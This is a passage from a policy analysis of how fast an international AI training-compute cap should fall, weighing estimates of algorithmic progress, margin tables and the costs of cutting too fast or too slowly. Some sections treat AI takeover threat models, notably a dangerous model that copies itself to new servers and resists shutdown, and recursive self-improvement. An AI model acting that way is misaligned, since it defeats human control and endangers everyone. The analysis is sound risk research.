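The effect can even reverse when the cap falls. In an example that Ho takes from an earlier version of the study, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. A future invention that followed the same pattern and saved a factor of ten at 10^24 FLOP would save a factor of about 4 at 10^23 FLOP and only 1.5 at 10^22 (own calculations). A cap lowered at the rate measured among ever-larger models would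 then fall faster than it needed to.

Estimates also depend on which model is the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, which according to the study gives a one-off twofold efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer. If a series of such models is instead compared with LSTMs, and compute grows at its past rate, efficiency appears to rise 63% every year. A cap starts from the best methods available when it takes effect, which already include transformers. With the transformer as the baseline, the remaining gains in the study come to a factor of about 9.5 (own calculation), excluding gains from better data and from everything after pretraining.

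Capping compute might also slow the search for new methods, because some inventions look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run, which the cap would prohibit. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithmic progress depends on the total compute spent on experiments, and if that compute grows half as fast, progress eventually slows by half too. But a limit on the size of each training run does not limit the number of runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. How much a cap slows research therefore depends on what else the law restricts, and MIRI's draft restricts a good deal more than the size of training runs.

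There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the slow figures. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results had to be extrapolated by several orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is nearly two orders of magnitude beyond that. The result also depends on how well the LSTMs were set up, and researchers have put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling transformers. The team ran no experiments on better data, which Ho thinks is the main source of recent progress, partly because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Labs that cannot scale up would also have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well in small runs, which the largest labs needed less in the past. It would be reckless to plan around 2.1 times a year, although scale dependence is a good reason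 to expect somewhat slower progress under a shrinking cap.

### Pooling the studies

Someone writing a schedule needs a single distribution for g, and so has to combine estimates that conflict. Tadepalli offers a recent example. He wanted to know whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the process to keep accelerating on its own, and one of the inputs was the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. He took a weighted average of four estimates, in natural-log units a year:

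- the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper chips (1.17, with half the weight)
- the halving time of 8.4 months for language models (0.99, one sixth)
- a halving time of nine months for image recognition (0.92, one sixth)
- the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that don't depend on scale (0.09, one sixth)

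The average is 0.92 a year in natural-log units (range 0.42 to 2.02), which is a factor of about 2.5 a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). The table compares this with the other estimates and shows what each one implies for the running example. The conversions and the last column are this report's own calculations.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval or range | OOM per year | Where a cap of 10^24 FLOP must stand after one year |
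|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, median slope | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 (all slopes) | 1.21 | 6.2 × 10^22 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | 1.30 | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 1 to 50 (95%, across families) | 0.78 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| The same study, regression with dates | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) | 1.30 | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | 0.55 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
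| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1.00 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | none given | 0.32 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) | 0.40 | 4.0 × 10^23 |

The gap between Tadepalli's 2.5 and Ho's 10 comes more from the choice of sources than from the weights, even though half of Tadepalli's total rests on the price of running models, which a cap on training doesn't affect. Without the price estimate, the other three average only about 2 times a year. Without the scale-independent estimate, the rest average about 3 (own calculations). The highest of the four is 3.2 times a year, so no set of weights could have produced 10. The three estimates that concern training cover data up to 2023 at the latest, before reasoning models, and none of them counts savings from later training stages. Ho's judgement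 includes both. Tadepalli's choice was sensible for his own question, which depends on the cost of running AI researchers, but his answer is too low for a cap on training.

His range is also too narrow for this purpose. To get the spread of the pooled estimate, Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source and does not add anything for the distance between sources. The result is a range of 0.42 to 2.02 that excludes 0.09, one of the four numbers that went into it. A pool that treats each source as possibly the right one has to include both kinds of uncertainty:

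variance of the pool = average variance within the sources + variance of their central estimates

Applying this formula with equal weights to four estimates of training efficiency, in OOM per year, provides a check on the wide distribution. The four are Scher's overall judgement, the estimate of 6 times a year from the Llama families, the estimate of 3.5 times a year from time horizons, and the 2024 estimate with its later interval of 1.5 to 64. The pool centres on 6 times a year, with an 80% interval from about 1 to 38 (own calculation, treating every interval as symmetric on a logarithmic scale). Its standard deviation is 0.63 OOM, compared with 0.55 for the wide distribution, so Ho's interval is about as wide as the published disagreement warrants, and if anything a little narrow. His centre is higher, mainly because he allows for gains after pretraining that these studies only partly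 capture.

Adding more studies of the same kind would not narrow the pooled range by much. Three of the four studies take their training-compute figures from Epoch AI, and Ho co-wrote two of them. Companies publish so little that these figures are quite possibly biased in one direction for recent models, which would make several estimates wrong together. A formula that treated the estimates as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty.

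For setting a schedule, the wide distribution is a better starting point than the narrow distribution or Tadepalli's pool. Its centre could well be too high for a shrinking cap, because of scale dependence, but it could also be too low for a cap that starts when much stronger models are available to learn from. There isn't enough evidence to say which correction is larger, so leaving the centre at 10 times a year seems more honest than adjusting it.

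### AI-assisted research

Most of the data behind these estimates come from years when AI did little AI research. If AI now does more of it, algorithmic progress may be faster than past rates.

Cunningham and colleagues study a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate that the loop would keep accelerating without more computing power or staff if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They stress that this estimate is rough and that the figure seems to be rising. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress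 is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If it had 9/15, or 60%, of the required strength, and staff and computing power grew steadily, progress in OOM per year would eventually be 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as without any help from AI. Because g is an exponent, a rate of 3 times a year would become about 16 times a year (own calculations based on the same model). The historical averages include very little of this speed-up, and even Ho's judgement dates from February 2026.

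The one long record that reaches 2026 shows little sign of a speed-up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year (own calculation). But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, the comparison covers only pretraining, and a seven-year average could hide a sharp change in the last year or two.

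A cap that holds capability constant would also weaken the loop, because researchers would no longer get a better assistant every few months. They would still have the strongest models trained before the cap, and would keep finding cheaper ways to run them and better ways to use them. Research is therefore more likely to start out faster than to accelerate endlessly. The faster start still matters, because if the schedule lags and new models overtake the old ones, the new models will speed up research that was already outpacing the schedule.

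## How an error in the rate grows over the life of a cap

Anyone who writes a schedule now will almost certainly choose a d that differs from g. The mistake does little harm in the first months, but it compounds for as long as the schedule stays in force. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for allowed effective compute gives the gap, in OOM, between what the law allows after t years and what it allowed on the first day:

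log₁₀ E(t) − log₁₀ C₀ = (g − d)t

A constant error in the rate therefore makes the error in effective compute grow exponentially. If g exceeds d by 0.3 OOM a year, the law allows twice as much effective compute after one year as at the start, about 30 times as much after five years and 1,000 times as much after ten (own calculations).

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) applies the same relation to a developer with a fixed dollar budget, multiplying its effective compute each year by 2.8 for better algorithms and by another 1.4 for cheaper hardware. The hardware factor doesn't apply to a cap counted in FLOP, because cheaper chips don't change how many operations the law allows. The paper's main conclusion, that cheap models eventually come close to the best ones, hardly depends on the exact growth factors, but the effect of a cap depends on them much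 more. Replacing 2.8 with 10 makes effective compute under a fixed cap about 340,000 times larger after ten years (own calculation).

Capability grows more slowly than effective compute. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 0.45%, the figure given earlier from Whitfill and colleagues, then ten times as much makes them about 2.8 times as long (own calculation). If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 10 each year and the cap falls by only 0.43 OOM a year, the longest task a legal model can complete would grow about 1.8-fold a year, or 19-fold in five years (own calculations, assuming the relation holds far outside the data).

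### How long a level margin lasts

The level margin M is the distance, in OOM, between what the cap allows on its first day and the danger level. Allowed effective compute reaches the danger level when the gap equals M, so if g is greater than d the margin lasts

t = M/(g − d) years

If g is equal to d or smaller, the margin never runs out.

Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP with a margin of 1 OOM, which puts the danger level at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Its designers trust the 8.4-month halving time and so set d at 0.43. The table shows what happens at different true rates of algorithmic progress (own calculations).

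| True rate of progress | g − d (OOM per year) | How long the margin lasts | Effective compute allowed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times a year | −0.18 | never runs out | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 2.7 times a year | 0 | never runs out | 10^24 |
| 6.35 times a year | 0.37 | 2.7 years | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 10 times a year | 0.57 | 1.75 years | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 50 times a year | 1.27 | 9.5 months | 2.2 × 10^30 |

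The rates of 1.8 and 6.35 are the ends of the narrow distribution's 95% interval, while 10 and 50 are the centre and upper end of Ho's later judgement. At Ho's central rate, a tenfold margin lasts 1.75 years. Starting the cap at 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24 would add only another 1.75 years, as would each further tenfold cut.

In the slow case the cap falls too fast. After ten years it would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 59 times tighter than the 3 × 10^21 FLOP needed to hold capability constant (own calculation). Both figures are below the 10^22 FLOP under which MIRI's draft leaves training unmonitored. By then inspectors could probably no longer enforce either limit, so the ten-year figure mainly illustrates how the error compounds.

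### If the rate changes along the way

The formula assumes a constant g. If progress varies from year to year, the gap depends on the average rate since the first day. Fast and slow years partly cancel out, but an error in the estimated average does not.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate these two sources of error. They tested forecasts of the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, by pretending to stand at a past date and predicting the years that followed. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

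error = τ × (true trend − estimated trend) + the sum of τ yearly shocks

The error from misestimating the trend grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of the error from shocks grows with the square root of time. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the two errors are typically the same size m years into the forecast.

For algorithmic progress, uncertainty about the trend becomes the larger part of the error much sooner, because studies disagree about the trend for reasons unrelated to yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. Their fits suggest yearly shocks of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 OOM for a technology that improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, slightly faster than DNA sequencing, the quickest in their data. The error from the trend overtakes the error from shocks of that size within five months under the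 wide distribution, and after two to six years under the narrow one (own calculations).

The trend itself may not last. Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating their halving time over many years, because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, let alone the 22,000-fold gain that the halving time implies.

A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, since some gains depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all gains do, so a cap would eventually bring g down to zero and the margin might never run out. But Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimates how much compute their development took, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. A slowdown would be welcome,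 but the choice of d should not rely on one.

If progress accelerates, the margin runs out sooner, and acceleration is most likely where progress is already fast. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress accelerates on its own in 85% of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the bottom fifth. This is partly because fast efficiency progress is one of his two conditions for acceleration, but the mechanism is plausible. The formula therefore overstates how long a margin lasts in just the cases where the margin is already short. If g starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.3 every year, a margin of 1 OOM lasts about 16 months instead of 21 (own calculation).

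Progress must slow eventually. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 OOM after AI has automated AI research. Ten years at 50 times a year would be 17 OOM, so the fastest rates can't continue for a decade. But the eventual slowdown doesn't help if the margin runs out in the first year. Forethought also estimates that such an AI, if trained with 10^28 FLOP, could become about 4 OOM more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a human. Human learning would then take about 10^24 FLOP (own calculation), which is where the cap in the running example starts.

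### Why averaging halving times misleads

The result of averaging several estimates of the halving time depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose halving times of 5, 8 and 14 months are equally likely. Their mean is 9 months, which implies an efficiency gain of about 102-fold after five years. But the five-year gains for the three halving times are about 4,100-fold, 181-fold and 20-fold, and the mean of those gains is about 1,430-fold, which matches a steady halving time of 5.7 months. Other averages give different results again (own calculations).

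| What is averaged | Efficiency gain after five years | Matching steady halving time |
|---|---|---|
| The cap that each halving time calls for after five years | 53 times | 10.5 months |
| The halving times | 102 times | 9.0 months |
| The rates in OOM per year | 244 times | 7.6 months |
| The efficiency gains | 1,430 times | 5.7 months |

Averaging the caps is a natural way for a committee to compromise, and it gives the loosest result. The mean is about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, mostly because of the member whose estimate is 14 months. If 5 months is right, a developer could legally train with 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, 78 times the amount allowed on the first day (own calculations).

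Economists met the same problem with discount rates, the yearly percentages by which they reduce the value of future benefits. Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their disagreement about a constant rate makes the effective rate fall over time. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two equally likely rates, 1% and 7%. The single rate that gives the same average present value is 3.96% for a benefit one year away and 1.69% for one a hundred years away. Over a hundred years, the 7% rate shrinks the benefit almost to nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% rate.

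Because efficiency gains grow over time, their average across the possible rates increasingly depends on the fastest rate, whereas the average of discounted benefits, which shrink over time, increasingly depends on the slowest. In the example with three halving times, the constant halving time that gives the same average gain is 7.0 months over one year, 5.7 months over five years and 5.4 months over ten (own calculations).

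Cropper and colleagues point out that this drift requires lasting uncertainty. If a new halving time were drawn at random every year, the average gain after five years would be only about 395-fold, and the matching halving time would stay at 7.0 months (own calculations). Uncertainty about algorithmic progress is mostly lasting, because researchers disagree about a long-run average. If the 5-month estimate is right this year, it will probably be close to right next year too.

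A cap need not fall at the rate that matches the average gain. Under the wide distribution, the average gain over five years corresponds to steady progress of about 550 times a year (own calculation), which nobody believes. The average depends almost entirely on the far upper tail, whose shape is a guess. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem when forecasting the cost of technologies. Uncertainty about the trend makes the expected cost grow without limit at long horizons, so they forecast the median instead.

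Medians and other quantiles give the same answer in any unit, so the median halving time, 8 months, produces the median gain, 181-fold. The chance that the margin has run out by a given date is closer to what a regulator wants to know. With d at 0.43 and a margin of 1 OOM, that chance under the wide distribution is 22% after one year, 55% after two and 75% after five. Under the narrow distribution, it is below 1% after two years and about 10% after five (own calculations, with the narrow halving time treated as lognormal).

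### Uncertainty about the danger level

These chances assume that the danger level is known, but it isn't. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and Barnett warns that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. This uncertainty is already at its full size on the first day of the cap, before an error in the rate has had any effect.

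Published estimates of the compute needed for very capable AI are highly uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 10^36.5 FLOP for artificial general intelligence, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. These figures come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls models of this kind fragile because modest changes in their inputs can shift the forecast date by decades. An AI could also become unacceptably dangerous long before it reached general intelligence, so the width of Cotra's range is more useful here than its centre.

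Let s_M be the standard deviation of the danger level in OOM, and s_g the standard deviation of the rate in OOM per year. If the two are independent, the uncertainty about how much margin remains after t years is

variance of the remaining margin = s_M² + (s_g × t)²

The rate contributes more than the danger level once t exceeds s_M/s_g. The value of s_g is 0.55 for the wide distribution and about 0.14 for the narrow one. The table shows when this crossover occurs under different assumptions about the danger level (own calculations).

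| Assumed uncertainty about the danger level | s_M | Crossover, narrow distribution | Crossover, wide distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation of a factor of ten | 1.0 | 7 years | 1.8 years |
| Cotra's range, read as a 95% interval | 2.0 | 15 years | 3.7 years |
| Cotra's range, read as an 80% interval | 3.1 | 22 years | 5.7 years |

With the narrow distribution, the danger level is the larger source of uncertainty for as long as a cap is likely to be enforceable, but with the wide distribution, the rate becomes the larger source within two to six years. In the first row, for example, the wide distribution contributes 2.75 OOM of uncertainty after five years and the danger level contributes 1.0, which combine to about 2.9. Learning the danger level exactly would reduce the total only to 2.75 (own calculations).

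The crossover may come earlier, because experience with existing models can narrow the range of possible danger levels. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lowers the probability that transformative AI requires little compute, because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced it. A regulator could treat the effective compute of models already in use as a rough lower bound on the danger level. The bound is rough because some dangers might take time to appear, or might appear only when someone modifies the model.

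An error in the rate can also distort forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. Cotra originally forecast a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

A delay before the cap takes effect also matters. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than today's, "potentially much more". Until then no cap is falling, so the margin shrinks at the full rate g instead of g − d. At 2.7 times a year, a margin of 1 OOM disappears in two years and four months, and at 10 times a year it disappears in one year. Unless negotiators reset the starting figure, a two-year delay under the wide distribution adds 1.1 OOM of uncertainty (own calculations), slightly more than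 the uncertainty from knowing the danger level only to within a factor of ten.

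## What it costs to cut too slowly and to cut too fast

The error from cutting the cap too slowly or too fast grows for as long as the schedule stays in force, but the two mistakes do different kinds of harm. A regulator who has to guess the rate of algorithmic progress, g, should therefore also consider which mistake is worse, and by how much.

### The argument for leaning towards fast cuts

The case for cutting faster than the best estimate of g rests on three premises: a cap that lags behind algorithmic progress may eventually allow someone to train a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall such a model after training, and governments can raise a cap that has fallen too far. If all three are true, a schedule that is too slow does more harm than one that is too fast by the same amount, and a careful regulator should lean towards fast cuts.

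The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to "slam on the brakes". It thinks the distance is hard to judge because companies can use small experiments to forecast a large model's loss, but can't tell from the loss whether the model could automate AI research. These forecasts also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. AI companies have also begun to say they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI accepts that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". But it calls its own figure of 10^24 FLOP a gamble, since nobody knows whether that is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

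The fog comparison works well for a cap's starting level. It also applies to the decline rate, because allowed capability keeps moving towards the cliff whenever the rate of algorithmic progress (g) exceeds the cap's rate of decline (d). But the comparison makes braking seem almost harmless, and most objections to fast cuts are about the harm that braking too hard would do.

Barnett expands on the claim about irreversibility by listing fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rating how hard each would be to reverse.

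| Difficulty of reversal | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can run without human help; continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods that need far less training compute |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
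| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

A cap that falls too slowly can lead directly to the top row. Nobody could prove that every copy of a dangerous model was gone, partly because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves more along the way. The bottom row includes much of the political damage that an overly tight cap might do, such as states turning inspectors away or losing the will to enforce the rules.

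Barnett also marks which losses can cause others, so the case for fast cuts is less settled than it seems. In his table, a refusal to accept inspection can directly cause the development of a dangerous model, so a loss that governments could in principle reverse may lead to an irreversible one.

Some failures are also harder to reverse than others. If a company has trained a dangerous model but not released it, a government can monitor what the company runs and watch for theft. Once the model is public, anyone with a few chips can use it. If the model can also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, Barnett doubts that even disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses would stop it. A cap that lags behind algorithmic progress makes this sequence possible, but someone still has to train the model, and it still has to escape or be misused.

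### Whether the harm comes suddenly or gradually

The argument is simplest if models are safe below a sharp danger level and catastrophic above it. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence involved no sudden jump, but by evolutionary standards it happened too quickly for other animals to adapt.

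Danger may instead rise gradually. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Part of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and part from each advance to a stronger one, and safety research lowers both. Under Gan's approach, there is no single point at which a cap fails. If the cap falls slightly too slowly, the risk rises slightly, and society may have time to notice and respond.

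Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the same model, covering the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that beats human scientists in every field. The risk from each further step in capability is nine times as high at the end of that period as at the start. If a cap allows capability that is too high by a tenth of this range, the risk per step is about 25% higher than intended, and if it is too low by a tenth, the risk is about 20% lower (own calculations). These effects are close in size, so if harm rises this smoothly, the case for fast cuts depends almost entirely on the claim that cutting too fast has only minor drawbacks.

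If a regulator believes harm jumps sharply at some level of effective compute but doesn't know that level, expected harm still rises gradually as the allowed compute rises. Suppose the regulator's best estimate is that the dangerous level is 1 OOM above the starting cap, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The chance that the law permits a dangerous model is then 16% on the first day. It rises to 31% if allowed effective compute drifts up by half an OOM, 50% after a full OOM and 69% after 1.5 OOM. If the cap falls too fast and allowed effective compute drops by 1.5 OOM, the chance is below 1% (own calculations). Cutting too fast therefore adds some safety when the starting cap was itself a guess, which a simple comparison of the two errors tends to miss.

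### Whether governments can raise the cap again

An overly tight cap could be hard to loosen, even though officials would only have to publish a higher number. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto an increase, and the director could seldom use the emergency power to change thresholds to loosen one. Meanwhile, an automatic schedule would keep lowering the cap.

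*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives several reasons to expect bans to last. Legislators usually have more incentive to pass rules than to repeal them. When a temporary ban is due to end, the coalition that won it still exists, and the industry opposing it has less money and influence. Scientists replaced their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. During a ban, investors quickly move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. Venture capital might return soon after the ban ends, but rebuilding a skilled workforce would take longer. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent because its construction costs were falling in the 1960s, then rose dramatically as safety regulation increased, and even its advocates hope only to get back to 1960s costs.

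A cap may also stay in place because people fear what would happen if it were lifted. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in capability when it ends. People who expect this jump may "repeatedly double down on a pause" or lift it only very slowly. An indefinite ban would mean giving up everything that safe advanced AI could offer, which in the very long run might be a loss comparable to a catastrophe.

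Research can still recover from an overly tight cap, though slowly, because researchers can retrain and published methods don't disappear. The premise should be that governments can usually undo such a cap, but late and with some losses. This is weaker than the original premise, but it still leaves a large difference between a delayed benefit and a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

### The costs of cutting too fast

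The most obvious harm from cutting too fast is the loss of useful new models. MIRI's draft limits this loss by letting people keep using models trained before the agreement and by allowing supervised exemptions from the cap for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Gan estimates what customers would lose if a lab spent several months on safety research before resuming development. They would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services under the least disruptive such policy and 13% under a more cautious one. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which the lab diverts computing power from its customers, which a training cap wouldn't require. But a cap that stays too tight for many years could cause a larger loss, because improvements in quality would never arrive.

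Some of the models a cap prevents would have helped with safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the people behind a proposed US-China deal on AI, argues that more capable models could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, and that studying weak models may teach little about strong ones. The author guesses that the chance of a "great future" is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with harsh uniform compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The gap between the first two guesses suggests that a crude cap may lose a great deal even when it prevents the worst outcome.

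Fast cuts also bring inspectors to small clusters sooner. MIRI set its 10^22 FLOP limit for unmonitored training partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't break the rules by mistake. A cap that falls tenfold a year reaches that limit in two years (own calculation). If the cap fell further, people would start to break the law without knowing it. MIRI says monitoring probably isn't reliable even for clusters at the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues add that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

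Winning support for the starting cap is already hard. A commenter on the MIRI post pointed out that the cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which a California law defines a frontier model. A schedule that soon widened the gap much further would need strong public evidence.

Finally, a cap that costs its members too much gives them a reason to cheat. Gan models this as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause AI development and share the burden of monitoring each other. A country that secretly resumes gains a lead unless its rival finds out in time to respond. In the worked example, each country values cooperation (C) at 2.5, an open race (R) at 1.0 and undetected cheating (T) at 3.2. The time available to detect cheating and respond must then be at least

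w = (η/(C − R)) × ln((T − R)/(C − R))

where η is the cost of monitoring, set at 27. This gives 6.9 months. The time actually available is 12 months at first, but it shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which lets a cheat catch up faster. It falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs.

The result is very sensitive to C, the value of cooperation. If an overly tight cap lowered C by 4%, to 2.4, the countries could sustain the agreement for less than a year. With an 8% drop, they could sustain it for less than four months, and with a 12% drop they couldn't sustain one at all (own calculations from Gan's formula and published response times). The payoffs are invented for illustration, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much governments value survival and control.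 But the direction of the effect is credible, because when cooperation is worth less, cheating is more tempting and each side will spend less on detecting it.

A cap that falls too slowly also weakens the agreement, because governments have little reason to keep bearing the burden of a cap that doesn't protect them. In Gan's example, each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk under the agreement lowers C by 0.03, so a lag that added a little over three points would do as much damage as the 4% loss.

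### If the agreement collapses

The most serious objection to fast cuts is that they could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. If harsh limits drive a major state out of the agreement, its developers could suddenly use all the chips and better algorithms that have accumulated in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

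Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines an extreme case. Plan A, from the research group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build data centres. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that might have taken a year without the deal would run 25 times as fast and take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish new algorithms, including those too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

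This could make the agreement unstable even if nobody wanted to leave, because a government that suspected its rival of preparing a secret project would be tempted to move first. The Plan A essay cites an estimate by one of its author's colleagues that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The essay also warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off than no slowdown, although its author thinks even a naive one is probably better than nothing.

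History offers some reassurance that progress would not rebound rapidly after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and rose very quickly from 1963, when drivers began using jet engines. The burst lasted only two years, and the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it. The essay concludes that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one, partly because the ban would reduce demand for AI chips and drive away investors and staff.

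However, these cases are a poor guide to a collapsed treaty, because most involve a pause that ended in peacetime, with no rival power about to gain a decisive advantage. Two governments that had just abandoned an agreement out of mutual fear wouldn't wait for venture capital to return. Demand for chips would also hold up better than the essay assumes, since people could keep using existing models throughout the agreement. The two defences of fast cuts are also in some tension. If bans tend to persist, a sudden jump is less likely, but an overly tight cap is also less likely to be corrected quickly.

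Another reply is that restricting experiments prevents some algorithmic discoveries, so they can't pile up for later use. This assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that algorithmic progress depends on the computing power spent on experiments. In their illustrative forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if growth in OpenAI's computing budget slows as the company expects. The reply only works if the agreement limits research as well as individual training runs, as MIRI's draft does.

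The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the idea that racing ahead avoids an overhang, because a developer that has just trained a powerful model has a huge stock of chips free to run many copies of it. It also argues that constant exposure to stronger AI doesn't teach anyone how to make it safe. These are good arguments against having no cap at all, but they don't help much in choosing between a moderate schedule and a harsh one.

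The decline rate has little direct effect on the size of the overhang. Suppose the agreement collapses after three years, when the hardware exists for a training run of 10^27 FLOP and algorithms have improved tenfold a year. Developers could immediately train with 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, a million times what the law allowed on its first day, whether the cap had fallen 30-fold or 30,000-fold by then (own calculations). Newly trained models would be weaker under the harsher schedule, but people would still have the older ones, so the jump from the best available model would be about the same. The overhang results mainly from having a cap while chips and algorithms keep improving, so it is a reason against fast cuts only to the extent that they make collapse more likely.

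*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do net harm from the claim that it would help less than it seems to. People often confuse the two, but only something like the first could reverse the case for fast cuts. Whether that first claim is true depends a lot on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. Forethought observes that if an intelligence explosion already has a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. If the risk is 10% and computing power would otherwise have been too scarce for an explosion, the stockpile of computing power makes things much worse.

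Governments can also shrink the overhang directly. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them if the deal failed. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since it would lose its own data centres too and the cheating country could already have copied its models elsewhere. It currently favours limiting new chips and factories first and letting software improve slowly, because adding data centres later is much easier than demolishing them. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using current AI. Limiting the total stock of chips alongside a falling cap would make an overly fast schedule less dangerous.

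### How large the cost ratio could be

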